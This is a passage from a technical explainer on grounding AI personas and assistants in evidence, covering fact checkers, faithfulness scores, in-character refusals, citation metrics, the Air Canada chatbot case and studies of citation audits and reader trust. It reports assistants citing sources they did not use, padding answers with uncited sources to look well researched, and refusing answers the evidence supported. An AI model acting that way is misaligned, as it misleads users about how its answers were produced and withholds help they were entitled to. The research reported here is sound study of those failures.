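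The model checks each fact against the retrieved scenes. If the scenes don't support a fact, the software asks the model several times, without the scenes, whether the story supports it, and keeps the fact if at least 60% of the answers are yes. Finally, the model rewrites the reply without the facts that failed. It may also correct a false assumption in the question. Asked how his friendship with Spock had influenced him, a model playing Anakin Skywalker without RoleFact accepted that the two were friends, although Spock is a *Star Trek* character. With RoleFact, the model denied the friendship and credited his training with Obi-Wan instead.

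The number of calls grows quickly. Suppose a reply contains six facts, two fail the first check, and the software repeats the question five times for each failed fact. RoleFact then needs 19 calls: one to write the reply, one to split it, six for the first checks, ten for the repeated questions and one for the rewrite.

The table shows results for GPT-3.5 on questions designed to lure characters into talking about other stories. The style ratings are human judgments of a separate sample of 200 replies.

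| Method | Facts with support | Supported facts per reply | Style rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile and retrieved dialogue | 61% | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| The same, then deleting everything not in the retrieved text | 65% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| RoleFact | 72% | 3.7 | 5.3 |

Strict deletion achieved a lower support rate than RoleFact, which lets some facts through from memory. The researchers measured support against the script, but the search returns only a few pieces of it, so strict deletion also removes facts that come from elsewhere in the story. A rough estimate from dividing the averages is that the plain reply had about 2.4 unsupported facts. Strict deletion reduced this to 1.5 but also removed one supported fact, while RoleFact reduced it to 1.4 and removed only 0.1 supported facts on average. RoleFact also reduced slips about later events from 26.5 to 14.7 per 100 replies in interviews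 about particular scenes.

Sadeq and colleagues also hid the names in the prompts, which made it hard for the model to use what it remembered of the stories. The support rate fell from 72% to 56%. Removing the retrieved text had almost the same effect, lowering the rate to 58%. RoleFact therefore depends on model memory about as much as on retrieval, and facts that pass only the second check are not grounded in the sense used here. Relying on such facts is acceptable for Harry Potter but would be a bad idea for a clinic, because a model can answer yes five times in a row about opening hours that changed last month.

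Later systems for fictional characters put more of their effort into preparing the evidence. *RoleRAG* (2025) uses profiles and books to build a knowledge graph, a network that links characters and places by their relationships. It merges a character's different names so that a search can bring together facts from distant chapters. ReverieMem goes further by using visibility lists to keep unsuitable facts from the model before it writes. Both approaches still need a final check, because a model can add claims that the evidence doesn't support, even when that evidence is perfect.

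### How a checker decides

Support between texts is called entailment. A checker takes evidence and a claim and determines whether the evidence entails the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose Ada's leaflet says that a sore arm is common for a day or two. This entails "some people's arms are sore after the injection" and contradicts "the injection never makes anyone's arm sore". It neither entails nor contradicts "a cold pack helps", so that claim fails the support test.

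WikiChat prompts a large model to reason about the evidence and then choose a verdict. A small classifier that outputs a probability for each verdict takes less compute. *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing* (Peng and Shang, 2024) trains a classifier of about 300 million parameters on GPT-4's verdicts. It agreed with GPT-4 on 93.5% of test pairs for the three characters in its training data and on 91.5% for other characters. It processed 151 pairs a second, compared with 26 for a two-billion-parameter model that agreed with GPT-4 only slightly more often. These percentages measure agreement with GPT-4, so a correct verdict counts as an error wherever GPT-4 was wrong.

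Human verdicts are a harder standard. Semnani and colleagues used human judges because, by their estimate, the best checker in Min and colleagues' 2023 study misjudged 13% of individual claims. If the errors were independent, such a checker would judge all six of Ada's claims about the flu vaccine correctly only 43% of the time (0.87⁶ ≈ 0.43). Newer models ought to do better, but the chance of at least one error still grows with the length of the reply.

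How much a checker helps also depends on the quality of the draft. If a checker correctly judges 90% of supported claims and 90% of unsupported ones, deleting the claims it rejects raises the supported share of a draft from two thirds to about 95%. If 95% of the claims are already supported, filtering raises the share to 99.4%, but for every 100 claims in the draft it deletes 9.5 supported ones to remove 4.5 unsupported ones. A checker that clearly helped the models of 2023 can therefore do more harm than good with a stronger model, unless the unsupported claims are dangerous.

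A character's voice makes an answer harder to check. "Your arm will be cursing me by teatime" means that the arm will be sore, but it shares few words with the leaflet. First-person speech also causes problems. In Huang and colleagues' medical study, the checker accepted a doctor's personal remarks in a chatbot's answers. RoleFact removes much of the voice before the check by restating the answer in neutral sentences, but the restatement can introduce mistakes, such as dropping a "might" or taking a joke literally.

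A checker's agreement with GPT-4 on replies that GPT-4 wrote, as in Peng and Shang's data, is weak evidence that the checker can handle thick dialect or irony. A developer can measure the effect of a character's voice by giving the checker each claim twice with the same evidence, once in plain wording and once in the character's voice. If both versions mean the same thing, any change in verdict is an error caused by the voice.

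### Checking before or during delivery

WikiChat holds back the whole answer until it has finished checking it. Five of the 40 participants in its study complained about the delay, which came mainly from fact-checking. Software can instead check and deliver the answer one sentence at a time.

Suppose a model takes one second to write each of five sentences, and checking each one takes another second. If the software waits for the last sentence and then checks all five in parallel, the user sees nothing for six seconds. If it releases each sentence as soon as it has been checked, the first arrives after two seconds and the last after six. If it shows each sentence before checking it, the user waits only one second for the first, but the software has to take back any sentence that fails.

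Releasing each sentence as soon as it passes the check is faster and doesn't expose the user to known errors, but it limits what the software can repair. If the fourth sentence fails, the user has already received the first three, and the model has to continue from them. RoleFact's rewrite, by contrast, can rearrange the whole reply. The checker also evaluates each sentence before the model writes the next one, so it may reject a bold statement that the next sentence would have qualified.

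Showing unchecked sentences is hard to justify in a clinic's assistant. A patient who hears a wrong dose may stop listening before the correction, and spoken words can't be deleted. In a game, a detective who quickly corrects himself about the culprit might even sound natural. Prewritten answers avoid the dilemma because a person checks the wording before the conversation, but the software can still choose the wrong answer.

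### Training a model to be faithful

Training can make a model more likely to write a faithful reply in the first place. For this, the developer needs a score for faithfulness. Peng and Shang treat a persona as a list of statements. A statement that is relevant to the user's question should entail the reply, and an irrelevant one should at least not contradict it. Over all statements i, the score is

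score = Σ [gᵢ × eᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) × nᵢ]

where gᵢ is the probability that the statement is relevant to the question, eᵢ the probability that it entails the reply, and nᵢ the probability that it does not contradict the reply. Most statements in a long profile are irrelevant to any one question and earn nearly a full point each. The researchers therefore subtract Σ (1 − gᵢ), the score of a reply that is neutral towards everything.

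Suppose Ada's profile has two statements, "Ada is a computer program, not a nurse" and "Ada cannot book appointments". A patient asks, "Are you a real nurse?" The first statement has a relevance of 0.9 and the second 0.1, so a neutral reply scores 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. The checker's probabilities here are invented.

| Ada's reply | First statement | Second statement | Score minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, I'm a computer program." | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 | 0.81 |
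| "No, I'm a computer program, but I can book you in with a nurse." | 0.91 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.00 |
| "What a good question!" | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| "Yes, and I've been one for twenty years." | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

The honest reply scores highest, and the false offer of an appointment cancels out the honest part of the second reply. The last two rows are less satisfactory, since claiming to be a nurse lowers Ada's score by only a tenth of a point more than dodging the question does. The gap is small because a relevant statement earns credit for entailment but carries almost no extra penalty for contradiction. A clinic worried about false credentials would have to add an extra penalty for them.

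The formula also requires the statement to entail the reply, which is awkward because a reply that combines two relevant statements should strictly fail for both, as neither is enough by itself. Peng and Shang explain the requirement more loosely, saying that the character should include the relevant information, which is closer to the reply entailing the statement. They trained their classifier on GPT-4's labels, and it probably accepts some replies that combine statements. In a comparison of seven methods for playing three invented characters, the resulting scores ranked the methods almost exactly as human judges did.

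To train a model, the researchers sampled two replies to the same question and kept the pair if the scores differed by more than 0.2. They started with about 100 pairs per character and trained on the pairs they kept using direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the better reply in each pair. For the invented characters, human ratings of a model with retrieval rose from 6.8 to 7.6, 6.8 to 8.2 and 5.8 to 7.0 out of 10. Each character answered only ten questions, but the human ratings are still more convincing than the gains in the score, because the training used a score of the same kind.

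Training a smaller model on invented conversations was less successful. GPT-4 wrote the exchanges, each faithful to one statement about a character. For six famous figures, this training lowered the average adjusted score from 3.5 to −0.7. An exchange that fits one statement can easily contradict another that GPT-4 was not given.

A trained model still needs retrieval for facts that change, such as the clinic's vaccination days. Training also provides no warning when a particular reply is wrong.

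### A bare instruction

A developer can tell a model in one line to "answer only from the documents below", but nothing enforces the rule. Semnani and colleagues observed that models tend to invent something when the search finds nothing relevant. They cite a 2023 study in which only 58.7% of the facts in Bing Chat's answers were supported by what it had retrieved.

Current models follow instructions much better, but giving a model relevant documents is not enough to make it limit its answers to what they contain. In the ReverieMem tests, GPT-5 mini rarely refused to answer when used with plain retrieval.

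The instruction is still worth including because it is easy to add and works alongside all the other methods. It is enough on its own where mistakes are harmless, such as in a game whose players know they are talking to an invented character.

### Saying "I don't know" in character

Each of these methods sometimes leaves the persona with nothing to say, a problem that prewritten characters have long handled. If no line matches well enough, NPCEditor returns one that the writer has set aside, such as "I do not know anything about it". After several of these in a row, the character suggests a topic it can talk about. Traum and colleagues recorded various non-answers with the survivor, so even the refusals are in his own words. They consider a refusal usually preferable to an inappropriate answer.

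Generated characters need a reason to refuse and a way to phrase the refusal. When WikiChat finds no usable facts, it skips the draft and passes "Sorry, I'm not sure" to the last step, where the model adapts it to the conversation. Peng and Shang's Spartacus recommended books on C++, a programming language, until they added a statement to his persona that he has no idea of modern technology. He then said that he couldn't help. They regard both behaviours as faithful, since some users enjoy hearing an ancient figure discuss modern things.

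A persona can make an unsupported claim even when it declines to answer. If a Charles Darwin persona says "I never gave it any thought" because its store has no relevant letter, it makes a statement about Darwin that may be false. "I find nothing about it in the letters I have here" stays in character and claims only that the search found nothing, which is true even if the search missed a relevant letter. Ada, a nurse persona, can say "My leaflets don't cover that, but the reception desk can tell you" without pretending to know nothing about nursing. If she hasn't seen all the leaflets, "I can't find that in my leaflets" is better.

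Refusals annoy people even when they are right. Six participants in the WikiChat study complained that it hadn't directly answered some of their requests, and Wikipedia turned out not to contain the information. Unnecessary refusals are worse, because the user loses an answer that the evidence would have supported. How many of them to accept depends on what a mistake would cost. If a right answer is worth b, a wrong one costs c and a refusal counts as zero, the persona should answer when its probability p of being right satisfies

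p > c ÷ (b + c)

For chat about a novel, where a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong answer about medicines does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 95%. The rule works only if p is realistic, so developers have to compare the software's confidence with how often it is right. NPCEditor similarly uses its training questions to set a threshold that balances wrong answers against needless refusals.

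The evidence often answers only part of a question. If a patient asks Ada whether the flu vaccine can cause a sore arm and whether it is safe with a particular medicine, the leaflets may cover only the sore arm. A system that judges the reply as a whole has to either reject all of it or allow a guess about the medicine. A system that checks each claim separately can keep the sentence about the arm and refer the patient to a pharmacist about the medicine.

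## Citations and how they are tested

A checker can remove Ada's unsupported claims, but the patient reading her answer can't tell whether it did. Citations let the patient compare each statement with the leaflet cited for it. But the citations can also be wrong, because Ada might cite a leaflet that doesn't support her statement, or one that supports it but wasn't used to write the answer.

### Three ways to produce citations

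A model can write citations together with its answer, a second step can look for sources once the answer is finished, or the system can return exact quotations from its documents.

| Method | Errors it prevents | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | Invented sources, if the software accepts only the numbers of passages it supplied | Wrong numbers, missing citations, sentences that go further than the passage |
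| Finding sources afterwards | Invented sources, and statements with no citation at all | Passages on the right topic that don't support the statement |
| Returning exact quotations | Invented or distorted wording | Quotations cut off from their conditions, out-of-date documents, anything the persona adds |

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, compared citing while writing with finding sources afterwards. They gave ChatGPT five numbered passages of 100 words each and told it to cite them. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the cited passages fully supported 74% of its statements. When ChatGPT instead answered from memory and a search program attached the closest-matching passage to each statement, the passages fully supported 27%. The two methods produced almost equally accurate answers, but those from memory often contained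 correct statements that resembled none of the passages, so the program had nothing suitable to attach.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, nevertheless recommend finding sources after the answer is written for high-stakes uses. They tested four methods of each kind, nearly all with a small Llama model. Two reviewers from a university library found citations that were fabricated or outside the reference collection in 37% of the answers with sources added later, compared with 41% of the answers with citations included during writing. This small difference between averages over very different methods is weak support for a general recommendation. One of the methods that added sources later also searched for evidence and verified it, whereas Gao and colleagues' program only took the closest match, which may explain some of the disagreement. Search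 made a much larger difference than timing, raising the citation score for citing while writing from 27% to 77% on one set of claims.

Quotations are the easiest to check, because software can compare them with the document character by character. An exact quotation can still be misleading, for example if "You can have the vaccine today" comes from a sentence that continues "unless you have a high temperature". Quoting also makes for poor conversation. Gao and colleagues tested answers that consisted entirely of the best-matching passage, cited to itself. These answers had an almost perfect citation score but were unnaturally long. Using only the first two sentences of the passage scored just as well but left out much of what the user had asked for.

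### Citation recall and precision

These scores come from ALCE, the benchmark that Gao and colleagues built. It measures how well citations support an answer in two ways.

Citation recall is the share of statements fully supported by their citations. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, when joined, entail it. Otherwise it scores 0.

Citation precision is the share of citations that do supporting work. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. It is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

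- the passage does not support the statement by itself, and
- the statement's other citations still support it without that passage.

Suppose Ada adds citations to her six claims about the flu vaccine.

| Ada's statement | Leaflet cited | Statement fully supported? | Citation does supporting work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic vaccinates on Tuesdays and Thursdays. | Opening times | Yes | Yes |
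| The injected vaccine cannot give you flu. | About the vaccine | Yes | Yes |
| A sore arm is common for a day or two. | Side effects | Yes | Yes |
| The clinic postpones the injection if you have a high temperature. | Before your visit | Yes | Yes |
| Flu viruses change from year to year. | About the vaccine | No | No |
| I gave hundreds of these injections in my years as a nurse. | None | No | No citation |

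The citations fully support four of the six statements, so recall is 4/6, or 0.67. Four of the five citations help support a statement, so precision is 4/5, or 0.80. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) is one of the papers that combine the two into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 0.73 here. If Ada dropped the citation for the claim about flu viruses, precision would rise to 1 and recall would stay the same.

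Recall happens to equal Ada's support rate here, but it counts only the claims that their cited sources support. If she cited a parking leaflet for the vaccination days, recall would fall to 3/6 and precision to 3/5, but the support rate would still be 67% because another leaflet in the store confirms the days. The 2025 survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* separates measures of whether text can be traced to evidence from measures of whether its citations are correct and complete.

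The rule about irrelevant citations matters when a statement has several citations. Suppose Ada writes "Come on Tuesday or Thursday, and expect a sore arm for a day or two", citing the leaflets on opening times, side effects and parking. The first two leaflets each support only part of the sentence, but both are needed to support all of it, so both count. The parking leaflet is irrelevant. If she also cited a general leaflet that covered both points, the rule would class the opening-times leaflet as irrelevant too, even though it confirms half the sentence. Human judges in the study gave credit for such partial support. Two leaflets that each support the full statement both count, since readers may want more than one source for medical advice.

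ALCE checks citations with an entailment model, which agreed with human judges on 85% of recall decisions and 78% of precision decisions. Using the same checker to choose answers and to score them can inflate the score. When Gao and colleagues generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall, the automatic score rose by 8.6 percentage points, but human judges found an improvement of only 4.6 points.

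ALCE requires a citation for every sentence, because nearly all the sentences in its test answers contained information. Unless testers exempt friendly remarks, such as Ada's about needles, they will penalise the persona for making them.

### A link that contradicted the answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a chatbot's answer contradicted the page it linked to. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after the death of a grandmother. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in its answer linked to a page on the same website, where the policy excluded requests made after travel.

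Moffatt booked two flights and applied for the refund within the 90 days, but did not get it. An Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline later argued that Moffatt could have found the correct information elsewhere on its website.

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected this argument because the airline had not explained why the linked page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Rivers found that Air Canada had negligently misrepresented its policy and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

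The link worked and led to a page on the right subject, but the page contradicted the answer, so the citation would score 0 for both recall and precision under ALCE's definitions. A checker that compared the page with the answer before the chatbot replied could have caught the conflict. The case shows that a company may remain responsible for a wrong answer even if the chatbot links to the correct one. It is not evidence about language models in particular, because the airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked.

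### Audits of deployed assistants

Audits of assistants in public use have found many faulty citations. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The trade website journalism.co.uk reports the results in *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Serious sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, and 45% had at least one significant problem of any kind. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

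In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited citations by search assistants and "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports. For each answer, they made two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the other recorded which sources supported it. Comparing the grids reveals citations that don't support their statements and supporting sources that the assistant failed to cite. It also reveals listed sources that the answer never cites, which can make the answer look better researched than it is.

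Citation accuracy for the research agents ranged from 40% to 80%. For Perplexity's agent, 97.5% of statements had no support in its own sources. This extreme figure warrants some caution because it relies on a language model's ratings of support, which correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62).

Results from other tests vary. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In another benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The tests use different questions and scoring rules, so none of these figures is a general error rate, and newer models may do better. According to the same paper, existing benchmarks for research agents test whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the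 cited web address exists. An assistant that answers from a closed store can avoid dead addresses because its software can look up every passage it cites, but it can still cite the wrong passage.

### Correct citations that the model did not use

A model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from memory, then find a passage that confirms this and cite it. The citation is correct, but the passage did not influence the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They regard citations added to a finished answer as unfaithful by design, since a source found later cannot have shaped the answer.

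How the model arrived at an answer can matter even when the reader finds that answer in the cited passage. For example, Ada's clinic might revise its leaflet so that a mild temperature is no longer a reason to postpone the injection. Ada's answer will change if she relies on the leaflet, but if she relies on model memory, she may repeat the old rule and cite the new leaflet, even though every earlier test found her citations correct. Wallat and colleagues are also concerned about law and medicine, where documents can be so complex that readers have trouble judging whether they support an answer.

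Faithful and post-rationalised citations look the same, so the researchers tested for the difference indirectly. They had Command R+, a model trained to answer with citations, answer questions from five retrieved documents. They then took a short phrase the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. A model that cited only what it had used should have ignored the added phrase.

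The original phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those cases, Command R+ cited the altered document 12% of the time if it had been chosen at random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

### Repeating the test with a control

A model might cite the altered document for reasons unrelated to the planted phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore repeated the test in September 2026 with a control. They ran the same input without the planted words and subtracted the result:

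attributable rate = share citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

The control is how often the model cites a passage without the planted words. For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim, the control must be zero, because removing the planted words restores the original input and, with randomness turned off, the model repeats its original answer. For passages from unrelated questions, the researchers had to measure the control, and the model cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

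The control makes a large difference when the answer already cites the passage for another sentence. Without the planted words, the model cited 100% of these passages somewhere in the answer, because the test had selected passages that it already cited. With the planted words, it cited 79% to 90%, which would look alarming without the control. Counting only citations for the sentence in question gives a more meaningful attributable rate of 11 to 20 percentage points.

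Khan and Bhuyan used an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and planted four words at a time in its sources. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

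The tests also included three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The table shows how often each model changed its citation for a claim to a retrieved passage it had not previously cited for that claim.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
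| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan put the original model's rate of unfaithful citations on Wikipedia-based questions at about one in seven. Pooling the three sets gives 145 out of 1,123, closer to one in eight. The rate for web pages is much lower, so a result from one collection may not apply to another.

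Training for correct answers brought no detectable improvement in citation, which is unsurprising because the training did not reward the agents for citing the right passage. The only statistically clear difference was R-Search's higher rate on web pages. The study may have missed changes smaller than about seven percentage points, the smallest it could reliably detect. The agents also had to answer from five fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches.

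It is less certain that the test measures unfaithfulness. The altered passage does contain the planted words, and Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model citing it might just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. A citation that does not move may still be post-rationalised, if the model generated the answer from its training and then cited the passage that matched best. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher or lower than one in seven.

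A more direct test is to change a fact in the store. Wallat and colleagues suggest that if a citation is faithful, altering the relevant information should change either the answer or the evidence the model uses. A developer could change Sherlock Holmes's address to 12 Baker Street in every passage. If the persona still answers 221B and cites one of the altered passages, the answer came from model memory. Personas based on famous people or books are probably at greater risk of this than a clinic's assistant.

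### Whether readers check the sources

Citations can make readers trust an answer more, but few readers check them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked ChatGPT their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links taken at random from other participants' questions.

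Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and five citations raised trust no more than one. Random links raised trust less than relevant ones, but the researchers report that they still raised it. Participants moved the mouse over a citation to see the link's address for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (just under 10%). When they inspected random links, their average rating was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. Participants who checked also tended to trust the answers less in general, perhaps because they already had doubts.

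Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, found similar behaviour in a study of 12 students who judged the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. ChatGPT's references attracted the most attention, but the students moved the mouse over only about 22% of them and clicked on 12%. Satisfaction with most of the assistants was still above 4 out of 5. The number of references is a poor guide to the work behind an answer. In repeated tests, Claude gave ten references every time, which Ouyang and Narechania attribute to a fixed setting.

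People describe themselves as more careful than this. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, but only 14 people said they always did.

The same researchers showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, with or without source icons or a statement of the chatbot's confidence. These additions had little effect on trust, and often none compared with a plain answer. The effect may have been weaker than in Ding and colleagues' experiment because participants could not open the sources in a screenshot. Participants were also poor at recognising errors, rating correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.63. One of the incorrect answers recommended starting a blood pressure medicine at five times the correct dose.

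In interviews with eight users, Warren and colleagues found a preference for short excerpts attached to particular claims, because these take less effort to check than a link to a whole page. One interviewee said that a link makes it seem as if "they actually went in and did research". This assumes that the citation is faithful, meaning that the assistant used the page to produce its answer, and checking whether the page supports the answer would not confirm that. Because so few readers look at sources, developers can't rely on them to notice bad citations and need to test citations before release.

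### Sources for a voice or a character

A spoken answer can't include a numbered link, and a persona that recites references soon stops sounding like the character. Ada can name a source aloud when it matters, as in "Our side-effects leaflet lists a sore arm as common", but doing this for every sentence would be tiresome.

Naming sources in character also creates new claims to check. If a Darwin persona says "as I wrote to Hooker in 1844", this implies that a letter with that recipient and date exists and that the letter supports the statement. A model can invent all of this and still sound like Darwin. It is safer for the software to copy the recipient and date into the reply from the stored record of the letter.

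While the persona speaks, a screen can show the evidence without interrupting the character, by displaying a short quotation from the document beside each factual sentence. The user can then see how much the persona has added. If Ada says "Your arm will grumble until the weekend", the leaflet's "a day or two" makes the exaggeration obvious. The screen can also mark sentences that have no source, such as a joke or an opinion the model made up for the character.

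When a user on a telephone or smart speaker asks "How do you know that?", the software should answer from its record of the passages it gave the model for the reply in question. If the model generates the answer without this record, it may cite a plausible document that it never used, which would be another case of post-rationalisation. Even the record shows only which passages the model received, not which ones influenced the reply.

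A text version of a spoken assistant can show the sources for what the spoken one says. *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems at the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library that draw on the same archive. Talk to TR is a life-size Roosevelt who speaks to visitors in the first person, and Campfire is a text chat for exploring the records. A museum with both could give visitors a code that opens their spoken conversation in the text chat, with the letters behind each reply. The code would have to open the records that the software retrieved during the conversation. A new search might find letters that support what the simulated Roosevelt said, but it would only add sources to a reply already given.

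## How much grounding reduces errors

Researchers can measure how much a knowledge store helps by asking an assistant the same questions with and without it. Hardly anyone has run this test on a persona-based assistant. The closest studies mostly compare different ways of supplying a character's facts, so the best evidence on the size of the effect comes from assistants without a persona.

### Four ways to give a character its facts

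In *Beyond Simple Personas*, Pal and Traum (2025) used characters that had already talked to museum visitors: SGT Blackwell, a virtual soldier, and Ada and Grace, the Boston Museum of Science's twin guides (this Ada is not the clinic's). Blackwell's script has 96 different answers and the twins' has 136.

NPCEditor chose a line from the script, as it had in the museums. In the other three systems, GPT-4o wrote a new reply, and only the information in its prompt differed. One prompt contained a prose summary of the script. Another contained a knowledge graph of the script, made up of short statements with a subject, a relation and an object. The third, in the RAG version, contained the three earlier questions most similar to the visitor's, with their answers.

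The test had 397 questions for Blackwell and 192 for the twins. Lynx, a model trained to detect hallucinations, compared each generated reply with all of the character's scripted lines and gave it a support score from 0 to 1. Gemini rated style and relevance out of 5. Each cell gives Blackwell's score first and the twins' second.

| Method | Support | Style | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | 0.73 / 0.87 | 3.65 / 3.85 | 4.53 / 4.67 |
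| Prose summary | 0.54 / 0.81 | 3.85 / 3.98 | 4.46 / 4.53 |
| RAG | 0.36 / 0.77 | 3.94 / 4.00 | 4.35 / 4.41 |
| NPCEditor | Not scored | 4.18 / 4.04 | 3.46 / 3.29 |

RAG had the lowest support scores, but the comparison was uneven. Its prompts averaged 110 to 131 tokens, while the other two methods included a condensed version of the whole script in every prompt (over 2,000 tokens for Blackwell and 4,400 for the twins). RAG also produced the longest replies, which gave it more opportunities to add unsupported claims. A script this short may not require retrieval, although the long prompts delayed the start of a reply by several seconds.

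The knowledge graph's high score may partly reflect evasive answers. When asked whether he likes Thanksgiving, Blackwell referred the visitor to "the PAO", presumably the army's public affairs officer, a safe answer because it doesn't address Thanksgiving. When a visitor asked which twin was older, the knowledge-graph version replied that it didn't have that information. The answer was in the script, in a joke about Grace's program finishing twenty minutes earlier, which the RAG version found and used.

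Among the three generated versions, those with higher support scores have lower style scores. Retrieved lines preserve a character's way of talking, and GPT-4o seems to have imitated it while adding its own material. However, the differences in style are small, and not all are statistically significant.

All four systems had access to facts about the character in some form. The study didn't include a version of GPT-4o that was given only Blackwell's name and job, so it can't show how much any of the methods reduced errors.

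### Van Gogh with and without his memories

Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola (2025), in *Cognitively-Inspired Episodic Memory Architectures for Accurate and Efficient Character AI*, did include such a version. They built a Vincent van Gogh persona with 1,774 first-person "memories" that a language model wrote from a 976-page biography and the painter's correspondence. For each question, the software retrieves up to three memories, along with details such as the date, place and emotions.

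The version without retrieval used the same description of Van Gogh's character but none of the memories. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers to 33 questions, 30 of which it had generated. It rated the full system better 23 times and the version without retrieval better four times, with six ties.

This is evidence that GPT-4 judged the answers to be better because of the memories, but not that the memories made them more accurate. The judging instructions mentioned depth and creativity as well as accuracy, and a specific anecdote can be judged deeper than a vague answer even if one of its details is wrong. Arias Gonzalez and DiPaola acknowledge that they did not check the facts comprehensively. To find hallucinations, they mainly looked for places where the Van Gogh persona referred to himself in the third person, and they found none in about 200 conversations. They also asked about a date on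 which nothing notable had happened, and the persona replied that it had no specific memories of it.

A second comparison was with ordinary RAG, which retrieved raw passages from the biography and letters. An automatic test on 60 questions measured the share of claims in each answer that the retrieved text supported.

| Model | Prepared memories | Ordinary RAG | Judge's preference on the 33 questions |
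|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 6 wins each, 21 ties |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 15 to 8 for the memories, 10 ties |
| GPT-3 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 15 to 6 for the memories, 12 ties |

With GPT-4, the prepared memories raised the support rate by 15 percentage points, but the judge had no preference. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 had learned enough about Van Gogh in training to answer well even from poorer passages. If so, retrieval should matter more for a lesser-known person. Even with the prepared memories, about a quarter of GPT-4's claims were not supported by what it had retrieved, though many of them may have been true.

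### An archive assistant without a character

*Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant of the same name for the University of South Carolina's civil rights archives. The paper gives the assistant no character or biography, so it is not a persona in the sense used here. It is still relevant because museums and libraries are likely to build personas on similar archives.

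The first version covers the papers of John Henry McCray, a Black newspaper publisher and political organiser. The researchers tested three designs on 50 factual questions and 10 that called for judgement. The first was a small Llama model trained on McCray's papers. The second returned expert-approved answers with their sources. The third, a hybrid, used an ordinary Llama model to answer low-risk questions and switched to the approved answers when the subject was sensitive or the model's answer was uncertain.

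The system of approved answers scored highest on the factual questions, followed by the hybrid and then the trained model. Two Llama models without the archive came last. This ranking is weak evidence about grounding, because the developers had built the approved answers from the test questions. The scores also measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. A correct answer of several sentences loses points when the reference is a few words long, which probably explains the ordinary Llama model's low score.

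None of the tested designs searched McCray's papers while answering. Training on the papers stores their contents in the model's weights, where nobody can look up the source of a statement. The trained model's advantage over the other Llama models is therefore evidence for training on an archive, but not for retrieving from one.

### Stronger evidence from plain assistants

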